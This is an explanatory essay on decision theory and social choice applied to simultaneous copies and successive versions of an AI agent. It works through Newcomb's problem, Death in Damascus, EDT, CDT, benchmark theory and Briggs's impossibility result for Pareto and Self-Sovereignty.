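# How an AI agent's copies and successive versions should combine their choices

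## What does it mean for copies of one agent to decide together?

Decision theory studies how a single agent should choose when it is unsure of the facts, and social choice theory studies how a group should turn its members' opinions into one choice. Both apply to AI agents, because one model can run as several copies at the same time and its developers replace it with later versions. These copies and versions may all want the same things and still disagree about what to do.

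Suppose a company runs an AI model as two copies that look after its payment software. Both have the same goal, a service that works well for customers, and both must recommend whether a proposed code change should go live. Copy 1 has read the change and the test results, which are clean. Copy 2 has read the log of past outages, two of which began with changes to the same part of the code. Copy 1 recommends shipping the change, and Copy 2 recommends holding it back. The company can't do both, so it needs a way to turn two recommendations into one decision.

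### Equal values, opposite preferences

A *credence* is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 that obeys the laws of probability, so an agent with credence 0.1 that the change hides a serious fault has credence 0.9 that it does not. A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry, the standard view is that beliefs and values together determine what an agent chooses, though not everyone agrees. Credences represent the beliefs, and utilities represent the values. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that it will happen.

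Say that both copies assign utility 10 to shipping a sound change, −30 to shipping a faulty one and 0 to holding the change back. After reading the tests, Copy 1 has credence 0.1 in a fault. After reading the outage log, Copy 2 has credence 0.5. The expected utility of shipping is then:

- for Copy 1, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6
- for Copy 2, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−30) = −10

Holding back is worth 0 to both, so Copy 1 prefers to ship and Copy 2 prefers to hold. The break-even point is a credence of 0.25 in a fault, and any two copies on opposite sides of it will disagree even if their utilities are identical. Values here are about outcomes, while preferences are about options and depend on both values and beliefs, so the copies share values but not preferences.

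The copies share a utility scale, so the 6 and the −10 are in the same units. We can therefore say that Copy 2 sees more to lose from shipping than Copy 1 sees to gain, a comparison we couldn't make from ballots in an ordinary election because they have no common unit.

A *decision rule* is a function that takes a decision problem (the options, their possible outcomes, the utilities and the credences) and returns a ranking of the options or a set of permissible ones. The obvious example is to choose whatever has the highest expected utility, although decision theorists dispute how to calculate the expectation when the choice is itself evidence about the world. A *social choice function* takes the preferences of several voters and returns a collective choice. List's *Social Choice Theory* describes the wider field as the study of collective decision procedures, whose inputs may be votes, preferences,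 judgments or welfare. Majority rule, the best-known procedure, produces a tie when two copies vote for different options.

The company could therefore merge the copies' credences and apply a decision rule to the result, or it could let each copy apply the rule separately and then merge the resulting preferences. The two methods may lead to different decisions.

### Jeffrey's slogan and Briggs's voters

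The idea that even one person's decision might be a kind of vote goes back to a problem in the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. In *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey rated an act by how well things would probably stand given that the agent performed it. This method can favour an act that is a sign of good things but does nothing to bring them about. Jeffrey did not want to solve the problem by building causation into the theory, so in the second edition, in 1983, he offered a maxim instead: "Choose for the person you expect to become once you have chosen."

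According to Rabinowicz (2012), in *Ratifiability and stability*, the maxim is to make decisions that one can ratify after making them. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* describes the resulting procedure. The agent first rules out every option that, once chosen, would look worse than some alternative, and then maximises expected utility among the rest.

Choosing turns an agent into a different person in the sense that it changes the agent's evidence. The agent now knows what it chose, and sometimes that fact bears on other things. A standard example is Death in Damascus, which Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* takes from Gibbard and Harper. A traveller in Aleppo learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow. Death predicts people's movements extremely reliably, has already predicted which city the traveller will be in, and will wait there. The traveller can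 stay in Aleppo or go to Damascus. Surviving is worth 1000 and dying 0. Whichever city he chooses, he becomes practically certain that Death is there and wishes he had chosen the other.

Call the traveller as he would be after each choice the *future self* for that option. The two future selves want exactly the same thing, which is to live. They differ only in their credences, and those differ only because each has learned of a different choice. To write down what a future self thinks, Podgorski divides the possibilities into *causal situations*, states of the world outside the agent's control that fix what each act would bring about. Here there are two, Death in Aleppo and Death in Damascus. The value of option X by the lights of the self who has chosen Y is then

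V_Y(X) = Σ Pr(C_i | Y) × U(C_i & X),

where the sum runs over the causal situations C_i, Pr(C_i | Y) is the agent's credence in C_i given that it chooses Y, and U(C_i & X) is the utility of doing X in that situation. Treating Death as infallible, for simplicity, gives these values:

| Option | Self who has chosen Aleppo | Self who has chosen Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 0 | 1000 |
| Go to Damascus | 1000 | 0 |

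Each column shows how one future self scores the options. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, states Jeffrey's test in a precise form that is easy to apply to such a table. An option X is ratifiable if it is "optimal if chosen", which means that V_X(X) is at least as great as V_X(Y) for every alternative Y. Neither of the traveller's options passes, since each future self gives its own choice 0 and the alternative 1000, so a traveller who insists on a ratifiable option can choose neither.

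Jeffrey's test gives each future self a say only over its own option, which it can veto. R. A. Briggs (2010), in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, let every future self rank all the options, so that a decision rule becomes a voting rule and the agent's possible future selves are its voters. As Podgorski remarks, the options are then both the candidates and the voters. Decision theorists can then use results about elections. Briggs argued that the well-known counterexamples to the leading decision theories have the structure of voting paradoxes, and that no decision rule satisfies both of two conditions that look reasonable for such a vote, a Pareto condition and one called Self-Sovereignty.

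Briggs also held that most decisions cause no trouble of this sort, because they are like elections in which the voters are unanimous. For example, taking an umbrella is no evidence about the weather, so the self who has taken one and the self who has left it at home have the same credence in rain. They therefore rank the two options the same way, and any plausible voting rule will preserve that ranking.

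### Future selves, copies and later versions

Briggs's electorate has one voter for each option. Only one of these voters will ever exist, and the result of the vote determines which. The agent can work out their votes in advance from its present credences conditional on each choice. The voters cannot confer, and conferring would not help them, because the traveller who has chosen Damascus and the traveller who has chosen Aleppo hold contradictory pieces of evidence, which no single body of evidence could contain.

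The company's two copies are in a different position because both exist now and both will still exist tomorrow, whether or not the change has gone live. What Copy 1 learned from the tests is consistent with what Copy 2 learned from the log, and a third party could read both. If the software allows it, the copies can exchange files, summaries or just their credences before anyone counts votes. Otherwise, each has to guess what the other has seen. Unlike the traveller, a copy may also be unsure which of the copies it is.

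A version of an agent that has run for another month, or been through another round of training, normally has whatever its predecessor recorded plus whatever has come in since. Messages can only go from earlier versions to later ones. However, the earlier version moves first, which lets it restrict what the later one can do. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, states that an agent can commit itself to a future decision unless its future copy will not remember the commitment or will have different preferences. He lists several ways to commit, such as putting money in escrow, making a public promise, or being tied to the mast before the sirens are in earshot. An agent with access to its own decision algorithm could rewrite it.

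Armstrong's exception for memory affects which realisations of an agent count as copies and which as later versions. His main example is Sleeping Beauty, the subject of an experiment who goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday. If a coin has landed tails, the experimenters wipe her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. On Sunday she can commit both later selves to a plan, but on Monday she cannot commit her Tuesday self, who will not remember Monday. Although the Monday self comes first, the memory loss makes the two selves much like copies in sealed rooms. Armstrong treats the case in which a machine creates one or two Beauties in separate, identical rooms as a variant of the same problem. Whether two realisations of an agent are copies or successive versions therefore depends on what information passes between them as well as on when they exist.

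### The designer's part in drawing the boundary

Whoever builds a program decides what passes between its copies. Conitzer (2019) starts from this point in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*. Economists occasionally ask whether a household is one agent or several, but they usually take an agent's identity as given. Conitzer argues that designers of AI systems cannot do this, because there is no natural answer to what counts as one agent in such a system.

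His example is a fleet of self-driving cars. All the cars of one make receive the same software updates, perhaps based on data recorded by some of them, so it is awkward to say that each car contains its own agent, and they look more like parts of one large system. Yet an owner may well expect her car to put her safety first and keep her location private, and she may not buy a car that does neither. The boundary between agents also need not be the same for every purpose. Cars could pool all their data while each protected its own occupants, or keep their data to themselves while each weighed everyone's safety equally.

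Designers can similarly choose how much a system remembers and shares between nodes. Conitzer describes a range from systems that forget everything immediately to systems in which every node instantly has all the data about all users. He suggests that we may think of a system as several agents if two nodes share no information, or if a node loses its memory before it starts to represent a new user. He makes this suggestion in a research agenda and offers no test for when two nodes share enough to count as one agent.

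Even without a test, the point matters in practice for the payment software. An engineer could give both copies the tests and the log before either formed a view. If the copies reason alike, they will then have the same credences and nothing to vote on. That is often the easiest solution, but it is not always possible. The material may be too long for every copy to read, or the log may hold one client's data that a copy working for another client must not see. In such cases the designer has good reason to keep the copies' information separate, but will need a rule for resolving the disagreements that result.

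### What shared values rule out

Here, *shared values* means that copies and versions assign the same utility to every fully described outcome. This is a strong assumption, but without it their disagreements would not be only about the facts.

Successive versions of an agent may not share the same values. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, considers someone deciding whether to have a child, whose present values may favor not having one while the values he would have as a parent favor having one. Pettigrew argues that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. This is also a problem of combining preferences, but it is harder than the company's because the selves could agree on every fact and still want different things, and they have no common utility scale. Retraining can change a model's values along with its beliefs, so one has to check in each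 case whether a later version shares its predecessor's values.

Copies that exist side by side can want different outcomes even when they state their preferences in identical words, because "my" refers to something different for each copy. Armstrong illustrates this with two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong". They hold the same principle, but it sets them against each other if they live in different countries. A Sleeping Beauty devoted to an impersonal cause, such as Armstrong's examples of paperclips and shareholder value, wants the same outcomes on Monday as on Tuesday. So does one who counts everybody's welfare equally. A selfish Beauty wants different outcomes on the two days, although she would sum up her preferences as "everything to me!" on both. Her Monday self may be unwilling to give up one chocolate so that her Tuesday self can have three.

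A designer could easily build copies with conflicting goals, as Conitzer's example of two cars shows. The cars run the same program, but each represents its own owner. When they pass each other on the road, each can drive aggressively or defensively. Driving aggressively is better for a car's owner whatever the other car does, but both owners would be better off if both cars drove defensively than if both drove aggressively. Sharing data would not align the cars' goals. Conitzer sees some appeal in the argument that each car should drive defensively anyway, because the other runs the same algorithm and is sure to do the same. That argument would give selfish cars a reason to cooperate, but it would not make their values any more alike.

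A simple way to check whether copies share a goal is to replace each pronoun in it with the name of what it refers to. "Keep the payment service working for customers" contains no pronoun, so it is the same for both of the company's copies. But suppose Copy 1 had written the change, and each copy's instructions were "get my work into production". Copy 1 would then have a reason to ship the change that Copy 2 lacked, and would still have it after reading the outage log.

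## How can familiar decision rules be read as votes among future selves?

Death in Damascus is hard because the traveller's choice is evidence about where Death is waiting. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, including evidential decision theory (EDT), causal decision theory (CDT) and benchmark theory (BT). An agent can apply all three to a single table of how each of its possible future selves values each option. The rules differ in which entries they use and how much weight they give each one.

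### Options as candidates and voters

Each entry in the table is a value V_Y(X) = Σ Pr(C_i | Y) × U(C_i & X), the score that the self who has chosen Y gives to option X. With two options, A and B, the table looks like this:

| Option | Self who has chosen A | Self who has chosen B |
|---|---|---|
| A | V_A(A) | V_B(A) |
| B | V_A(B) | V_B(B) |

Each row is a candidate and each column is one voter's ballot, so every option appears as both a candidate and a voter. A table for the company's two copies would instead have shipping and holding as its rows and Copy 1 and Copy 2 as its columns, and neither copy would belong to a particular option.

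Because the selves share one set of utilities, we can add or subtract entries across voters.

Newcomb's problem shows how to fill in the table. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, takes it from a 1969 paper by Robert Nozick. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The causal situations are "box full" and "box empty". Suppose that utility is proportional to money, in thousands of dollars, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes. The one-boxing self then has credence 0.99 that the box is full. She values taking one box at 0.99 × 1000 = 990 and taking two at 0.99 × 1001 + 0.01 × 1 = 991. The two-boxing self, who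 has credence 0.01 that the box is full, gets 10 and 11. If the predictor is practically infallible, the entries become:

| Option | Self who has taken one box | Self who has taken two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1000 | 0 |
| Take two boxes | 1001 | 1 |

The two selves disagree by 1000 about how much money is on offer, but they agree that taking two boxes is better than taking one by 1.

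### EDT: each self scores its own option

EDT rates an option by its expected utility given that the agent chooses it, Σ Pr(C_i | X) × U(C_i & X), which equals V_X(X). It uses only the diagonal of the table from top left to bottom right. Read as a voting rule, this means that each self scores only its own option, and the option with the highest score wins. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box scores 1000 and taking two scores 1, so an agent who follows EDT takes one box.

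An agent who follows EDT takes one box even though both voters prefer two, because EDT doesn't count how each voter compares the options. Instead, it compares a score from a voter who thinks the box is full with a score from a voter who thinks it is empty.

The traditional complaint about EDT is that it amounts to "managing the news", in the philosopher David Lewis's phrase. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* describes the objection that EDT favours acts that bring good news about the world even when they make it worse than the alternatives would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry distinguishes auspicious acts, which are signs of something good, from efficacious acts, which cause it. Its example is a pair of psychological twins, each of whom can cooperate or not. One twin's cooperating is good evidence that the other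 is cooperating too, but doesn't cause it, and each twin does better by not cooperating whatever the other does. Conitzer's two cars, which run the same program, are in much the same position.

According to *Tournament Decision Theory*, most decision theorists would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem but lay people are split, and the intuition against EDT is much firmer in medical versions of the problem. In one such version, a gene causes both a liking for cigarettes and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking would be bad news about one's genes, but quitting would not change them, so it seems silly for someone who enjoys smoking to quit just to avoid the bad news.

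### CDT: a weighted vote

CDT rates an option by the good it is likely to do, and uses the agent's present credences in the causal situations:

CDT score of X = Σ_i Pr(C_i) × U(C_i & X).

No future self appears in this formula, but we can bring them in with the law of total probability. If the agent is certain to choose exactly one of the options, its credence in a causal situation is an average of its credences conditional on each choice:

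Pr(C_i) = Σ_Y Pr(Y) × Pr(C_i | Y).

Substituting this into the CDT score and changing the order of the sums gives

CDT score of X = Σ_Y Pr(Y) × Σ_i Pr(C_i | Y) × U(C_i & X) = Σ_Y Pr(Y) × V_Y(X).

So CDT takes a weighted average along each row. Every self scores every option, and CDT weights each self's vote by the agent's current credence that it will choose that self's option.

In Newcomb's problem, let q be the agent's credence that it will take one box. Taking one box scores 1000q + 0 × (1 − q) = 1000q. Taking two boxes scores 1001q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1000q + 1, which is higher by 1 whatever q is. Both future selves prefer taking two boxes, so no way of weighting their votes could change the result.

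The weights matter when the voters disagree. In the original Death in Damascus, where surviving is worth 1000 and dying 0, let p be the traveller's credence that he will stay in Aleppo. Staying has an expected value of 1000 × (1 − p) and going has 1000p, so CDT favours whichever city he thinks he is less likely to choose. As he leans towards Damascus, more weight goes to the self who has chosen Damascus and wishes he were in Aleppo. An election that worked this way would weight each voter by the forecast chance that the voter's own candidate will win.

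That is an odd way to weight votes, and philosophers had objected to the credences behind it for other reasons. Podgorski, following the CDT defender James Joyce, describes a traveller who knows that he is lazy and will probably stay at home. His laziness is no reason to go to Damascus, since he can make the prediction false just by choosing otherwise. Wolfgang Spohn, Isaac Levi and others hold that an agent who is still deliberating cannot have credences about which available act it will perform. If they are right, the weights in CDT's vote do not exist. EDT avoids the problem because it uses only credences conditional on each choice.

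### Egan's counterexamples

The symmetric version of the traveller's problem is a weak test of CDT, since nobody has a firm view of what he should do. A small change makes the answer seem much clearer. In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, the traveller's friends and family live in Aleppo, and he would rather die among them than die alone after a hard journey through the desert. With a practically infallible Death, the table in *Tournament Decision Theory* is:

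| Option | Self who has chosen Aleppo | Self who has chosen Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1100 |
| Go to Damascus | 1000 | 0 |

Each self still wishes he had chosen the other city, but the one who stayed thinks his choice lost him 900, and the one who left thinks his lost him 1100. Most people's intuition is that the traveller should stay. EDT also favours staying, because it values staying at 100 and leaving at 0.

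Under CDT the answer depends on p, the traveller's credence that he will stay. Staying scores 100p + 1100 × (1 − p) = 1100 − 1000p, and going scores 1000p, so staying is permissible only if p is at most 0.55. Suppose he finds the case for staying obvious and is 90% sure he will stay. Staying then scores 200 and going scores 900, so under CDT he must go. Going's lead over staying grows as he becomes more confident that he will follow the intuitive advice to stay.

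The best-known cases of this kind are in Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005; published in the *Philosophical Review* in 2007). Egan began with the argument that had converted him and many other philosophers to CDT, which is that EDT must be wrong because it recommends irrational acts in a range of examples. His own examples test CDT in the same way.

One of them is the Psychopath Button. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, which it would like to do unless it is a psychopath itself. It is virtually certain that only a psychopath would press, and that not pressing would show that it is not one. In the version that Wedgwood sets out, pressing is worth 10 to an agent who is not a psychopath and −90 to one who is, and leaving the button alone is worth 0:

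| Option | Self who has pressed | Self who has not pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Do not press | 0 | 0 |

If q is the agent's credence that it will press, pressing has a CDT score of −90q + 10 × (1 − q) = 10 − 100q, which is above 0 whenever q is below 0.1. So if the agent is confident that it would never press, CDT requires it to press, even though pressing would be almost conclusive evidence that it is about to die.

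Adding Jeffrey's ratifiability test to CDT does not help. Whichever option the agent chooses, the self who has chosen it prefers the other, so neither option is optimal if chosen. If only ratifiable options are permissible, the agent has no permissible option. If we suspend the test whenever every option fails it, both options become permissible. Yet the only rational choice seems to be not pressing the button.

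Frank Arntzenius and Joyce defend a subtler version of CDT. The agent calculates its CDT scores, raises its credence that it will choose the better option, and recalculates, continuing until neither option looks better than the other. In voting terms, the agent keeps adjusting the weights until the result is a tie. In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, the process stops when the traveller has credence 0.55 that he will stay, at which point both options score 550. The result no longer depends on his initial credences. But, as Podgorski objects, the process leaves him with credences instead of a choice, and it does not single out staying. Joyce's reply relies on David Velleman's theory that a decision is a kind of self-fulfilling belief.

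Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases refute CDT only if the familiar Newcomb cases already do, and that they add nothing to the argument against it. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* also defends CDT against Murder Lesion, another of Egan's examples. But the tables show that the future selves in Newcomb's problem rank the options the same way, so a defender of CDT can appeal to their agreement. In the Psychopath Button they disagree, and CDT needs some other justification for letting the agent's forecast of its own choice settle the disagreement.

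### BT: each self marks its option against a benchmark

Wedgwood wanted a rule under which an agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and would not press the button. His theory, which *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* calls benchmark theory, combines part of EDT with part of CDT.

Wedgwood keeps EDT's conditional credences and supports this with an analogy to belief. The sentence "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" may be true, and an agent may have excellent evidence for it, but it would be false if the agent believed it. Wedgwood concludes that a belief should be guided by how probable it is given that one holds it, and a choice by how good it probably is given that one makes it. The analogy is imperfect because believing the sentence makes it false, whereas pressing the button does not make anyone a psychopath.

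Wedgwood keeps CDT's idea that only comparisons within a causal situation matter. In the scene his paper's title alludes to, Frodo wishes he lived in better times, and Gandalf tells him that all they have to decide is what to do with the time they are given. Wedgwood compares the agent's causal situation to Frodo's times. No option can change it, so how pleasant or horrible it is should not count for or against any option. CDT already meets this requirement. If we add the same bonus to every option's payoff in the "box full" situation, all the CDT scores rise by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. EDT doesn't meet it, because the bonus raises the score of one-boxing much more than the score of two-boxing.

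BT removes such bonuses by subtracting a benchmark in each situation. The benchmark b(C_i) is the average utility of the available options in C_i:

BT score of X = Σ_i Pr(C_i | X) × [U(C_i & X) − b(C_i)].

Multiplying this out gives V_X(X) minus the average of V_X over all the options, so BT compares values within each column of the table. As in EDT, each self scores only its own option, but it now subtracts the average value it assigns to all the options. A self who believes that the box is full can no longer win just by being optimistic, because its optimism also raises that average.

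| Case | Option | V_X(X) | Average of V_X | BT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | 1000 | 1000.5 | −0.5 |
| | Take two boxes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | Stay | 100 | 550 | −450 |
| | Go | 0 | 550 | −550 |
| Psychopath Button | Press | −90 | −45 | −45 |
| | Do not press | 0 | 5 | −5 |

BT recommends taking both boxes, staying in Aleppo and leaving the button alone, which is what Wedgwood was looking for.

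With exactly two options, BT always gives the same verdict as an equally weighted vote in which every self scores every option. In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, for example, such a vote gives staying (100 + 1100)/2 = 600 and going (1000 + 0)/2 = 500. Staying wins by 100, as it does under BT. So with two options, we can think of BT as CDT without the agent's forecast of its own choice. The equivalence does not extend to three or more options. Wedgwood himself rejects the comparison with an election, replying to Briggs that his model is a deliberation in which the option with the most persuasive case wins.

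The selves can use benchmarks other than the average. If each self measures its option against the best one available, the agent minimises expected regret. If each measures its option against the worst, the agent maximises what Wedgwood calls relief. The choice of benchmark matters in the Psychopath Button, although Podgorski writes that it makes little difference when there are only two options. In that case, each self thinks its own option is the worse of the two, so both options have a relief of 0 and maximising relief ranks them equally. Minimising regret correctly favours not pressing, which scores −10 against −90 for pressing. But when each self thinks its own option is best, both regrets are 0, even if one self puts its option far ahead and the other puts its own only just ahead. Wedgwood chose the average to avoid both results.

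### Where the rules agree and where they part

When a choice gives no evidence about the causal situation, as with the umbrella, all the columns of the table are identical, so every self gives an option X the same value, v(X). EDT and CDT both score X at v(X), and BT scores it at v(X) minus a constant, so the three rules rank the options alike.

*Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* uses the "tickle defence" to argue that such agreement is common even in cases that look like Newcomb's problem. On this defence, an agent can often notice the desire, or tickle, that inclines it towards an act. Someone who feels a craving for cigarettes already has the evidence about the gene that smoking would provide. Her future selves would then have the same credence that she has the gene, so EDT would let her smoke.

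Asymmetric Death in Damascus cannot decide between EDT and BT, which both recommend staying. Wedgwood describes a case with the same structure in which they disagree. An agent must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. If the predictor foresaw Left, she put $100 in Left and $120 in Right. If she foresaw Right, she put $1,000 in Left and $500 in Right. In dollars, the table is:

| Option | Self who has taken Left | Self who has taken Right |
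|---|---|---|
| Take Left | 100 | 1000 |
| Take Right | 120 | 500 |

EDT recommends Right, by 500 to 100. BT recommends Left, by −10 to −250, because the self who has taken Left has missed only $20 and the self who has taken Right has missed $500. CDT recommends Left unless the agent is more than about 96% sure of taking Left. Wedgwood finds Left intuitive and thinks that taking Right would be managing the news again, but reports that many philosophers he asked disagreed.

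Intuitions are also uncertain when each self is content with its choice. *Tournament Decision Theory* discusses an example in which a predictor has foreseen which of two boxes the agent will take. If she foresaw A, she put $10,000 in box A and nothing in box B. If she foresaw B, she put $1,000 in box B, nothing in box A, and $1,000,000 in the agent's bank account. BT recommends A because an agent who takes A gains $10,000 over the alternative, while one who takes B gains only $1,000. EDT recommends B because an agent who takes B can expect to be a millionaire. Robert Bassett, who discussed a case of this form in 2015, thinks either choice is rational.

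BT therefore handles the cases Wedgwood built it for, but its other verdicts on two-option problems have less support. It does worse with three or more options, because adding a bad option can shift the benchmarks enough to change which of the others ranks highest.

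## Can a rule satisfy both Pareto and Self-Sovereignty?

When an agent has only two options, each future self has chosen one of them. A third option adds a self who has chosen neither of the first two but still has an opinion about which of them is better. The Pareto condition sometimes lets that opinion decide between the first two, while Self-Sovereignty never does, so no decision rule can satisfy both conditions once there are three options.

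### The two conditions

In *Tournament Decision Theory*, Podgorski restates Briggs's conditions using the table's entries V_Y(X) and an overall value O(X) that a decision rule assigns to each option. The two proofs here are reconstructed from his restatement, and Briggs's own may differ.

The *Pareto condition* is that if V_X(A) ≥ V_X(B) for every self X, and V_X(A) > V_X(B) for at least one of them, then O(A) > O(B). One self's preference for A is enough to rank A above B if no self prefers B. A weaker form applies only when every self strictly prefers A.

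Under *Self-Sovereignty*, whether A ranks above B depends only on how the self who has chosen A and the self who has chosen B value the options. Suppose two decision problems have the same options, and each of these two selves values each option the same in both problems. Then A must rank above B in both problems or in neither.

This still leaves a rule a lot of freedom. When it compares A with B, it can use the exact numbers and not just their order, and it can consider what the self who has chosen A thinks of a third option C. But it can't use anything that the self who has chosen C thinks.

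Pareto and Self-Sovereignty are compatible when there are only two options, because there is no third self to ignore. In that case BT, for example, gives the same results as an equally weighted vote, which always follows a unanimous preference.

### A tie that a third self breaks

Suppose that an agent must take one of three boxes, A, B or C, and that a practically infallible predictor has already filled them. If she foresaw A or B, she put $10 in each of those two boxes and nothing in C. If she foresaw C, she put $10 in A and nothing in the others. Call the self who has taken box A the A-self, and so on. In dollars, the table is:

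| Option | A-self | B-self | C-self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take B | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Take C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The A-self and the B-self are indifferent between A and B, and the C-self prefers A. Nobody prefers B, so by the Pareto condition A ranks above B.

Now suppose that if the predictor foresaw C, she put the $10 in B instead of A. Only the C-self's column changes, and the C-self now prefers B, so by the Pareto condition B ranks above A. But the A-self and the B-self value every box as before, so by Self-Sovereignty A must still rank above B, which is a contradiction.

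The proof depends on the stronger form of the Pareto condition. One could reasonably object that the C-self, who exists only if the agent takes an empty box, shouldn't break ties between the other two. Under the weaker form, the proof fails because two of the three selves are indifferent.

### A cycle among three selves

A longer proof needs only the weaker form, together with the assumption that the overall ranking is transitive. (If A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.) Let the A-self rank the options C, A, B, from best to worst. Let the B-self rank them A, B, C, and the C-self B, C, A. Scoring each ranking 2, 1, 0 gives:

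| Option | A-self | B-self | C-self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Take B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Take C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

We can easily set up a decision problem with the payoffs in this table. If the predictor foresaw A, she put $1 in box A, nothing in B and $2 in C. If she foresaw B or C, she filled the boxes according to that prediction's column. The selves all value money the same way and agree about what she would have done in each case. They disagree only about which case they are in.

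The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose she is right 90% of the time, whichever box the agent takes, and her mistakes are split evenly between the other two boxes. The A-self then values C at 0.9 × 2 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.85, A at 1 and B at 0.15, which is the same order as before. By the same calculation, all three rankings stay the same as long as she is right more than a third of the time, and a third is the rate she would achieve by guessing at random.

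The A-self and the B-self prefer A to B, and the C-self prefers B to A. In an altered problem, the predictor treats people who take C exactly as she treats people who take A. The payoffs and her record with everyone else stay the same, so the columns of the A-self and the B-self do not change. But the C-self now has the same credences as the A-self, and therefore also prefers A to B. Since all three selves prefer A, even the weaker Pareto condition ranks A above B in the altered problem. By Self-Sovereignty, A must rank above B in the original problem too.

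The other pairs work in the same way:

- If the predictor treats people who take A as she treats people who take B, the A-self comes to share the B-self's view and all three selves prefer B to C. So B ranks above C in the original problem.
- If she treats people who take B as she treats people who take C, all three selves prefer C to A. So C ranks above A in the original problem.

We now have O(A) > O(B) > O(C) > O(A), which is impossible. These are the rankings in Condorcet's voting paradox, where majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Self-Sovereignty excludes the view of the self who has chosen neither option, and in this table that self is the dissenter on each pair.

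This table also tests the three familiar rules. In the original problem, each self gives its own option a value of 1, and every column and row averages 1. So EDT, BT and CDT (with equal credence in each choice) all rank the three boxes equally. In the altered problem, where everyone prefers A to B, EDT and BT still rank those two equally, which breaks even the weaker Pareto condition. CDT now scores A at 4/3 and B at 1/3, which ranks A above B, as the Pareto condition requires. But CDT ranked A and B equally in the original problem, and only the C-self's view has changed since then, so CDT breaks Self-Sovereignty.

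### EDT and BT break Pareto

In that example EDT and BT only failed to break a tie, but both can also reverse a preference that all the selves share. EDT does this in Newcomb's problem, where it takes one box although both selves would rather take two. EDT satisfies Self-Sovereignty because it scores each option by the value that option's own self assigns to it.

BT satisfies Self-Sovereignty for a similar reason. It calculates X's score, V_X(X) minus the average of V_X, from a single column. But with three options, it can choose one that every self thinks is no better than the alternatives.

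Podgorski's example, Reunion in Babylon, adds a third city to Asymmetric Death in Damascus. Death's relatives are gathering in Babylon, and any traveller who goes there will die. If Death foresaw that the traveller would go to Babylon, Death is at the reunion too, and one of the relatives will find the traveller wherever he is and hand him over. The traveller particularly dislikes the prospect of dying in Babylon.

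| Option | Aleppo self | Damascus self | Babylon self | BT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1100 | −1 | −266.3 |
| Go to Damascus | 1000 | 0 | −1 | −366.3 |
| Go to Babylon | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The Aleppo self's average is (100 + 1000 − 1)/3, or about 366.3, and staying falls about 266.3 short. The Babylon self thinks all three options are equally bad, so going to Babylon is exactly average for that self and scores 0. BT therefore sends the traveller to Babylon, even though two of the selves think Babylon is worse than either of the other cities and the third is indifferent.

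Since the Babylon self is indifferent, this case breaks only the stronger Pareto condition. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* has one that breaks the weaker condition as well. An agent can press a red button, a green button or neither, and is confident that a duplicate in another room will make the same choice. In dollars, the payoffs are:

| Option | Duplicate presses red | Duplicate presses green | Duplicate presses neither | BT score |
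|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | 5 | 30 | 200 | −35 |
| Press green | 55 | 0 | 40 | −30 |
| Press neither | 60 | 60 | 60 | −40 |

Pressing neither button pays $60 for certain, and pressing green pays at most $55. So every self would rather press neither than press green, but BT recommends green.

Wedgwood accepts that nobody should choose such options and adds a filter. Before calculating the benchmarks, the agent sets aside any option it is virtually certain it will never choose, and any option that another one dominates. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every causal situation and better in at least one. Staying in Aleppo dominates going to Babylon, so the traveller ignores Babylon, and under BT he should stay. Wedgwood denies that the filter is ad hoc. A dominated option loses a direct comparison with the one that dominates it for any benchmark and any nonzero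 probabilities.

Podgorski objects that with the same filter, EDT would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He also thinks the filter gets the order backwards, because we can safely ignore absurd options only if a sensible rule would never have chosen them anyway. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* adds that applying the filter strictly leaves only one genuine option in Newcomb's problem, and so no choice to apply BT to.

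Briggs replies that we can get around the filter by making the bad option *nearly* dominated. In Podgorski's version, we raise the value of being in Babylon when Death foresaw Babylon from −1 to −0.99999999999. The Babylon self now very slightly prefers Babylon, so neither alternative dominates it and it passes the filter. It then wins easily, scoring just above 0 while the alternatives score −266.3 and −366.3. The traveller must therefore choose an option that the filter would have excluded before this minute change in one payoff.

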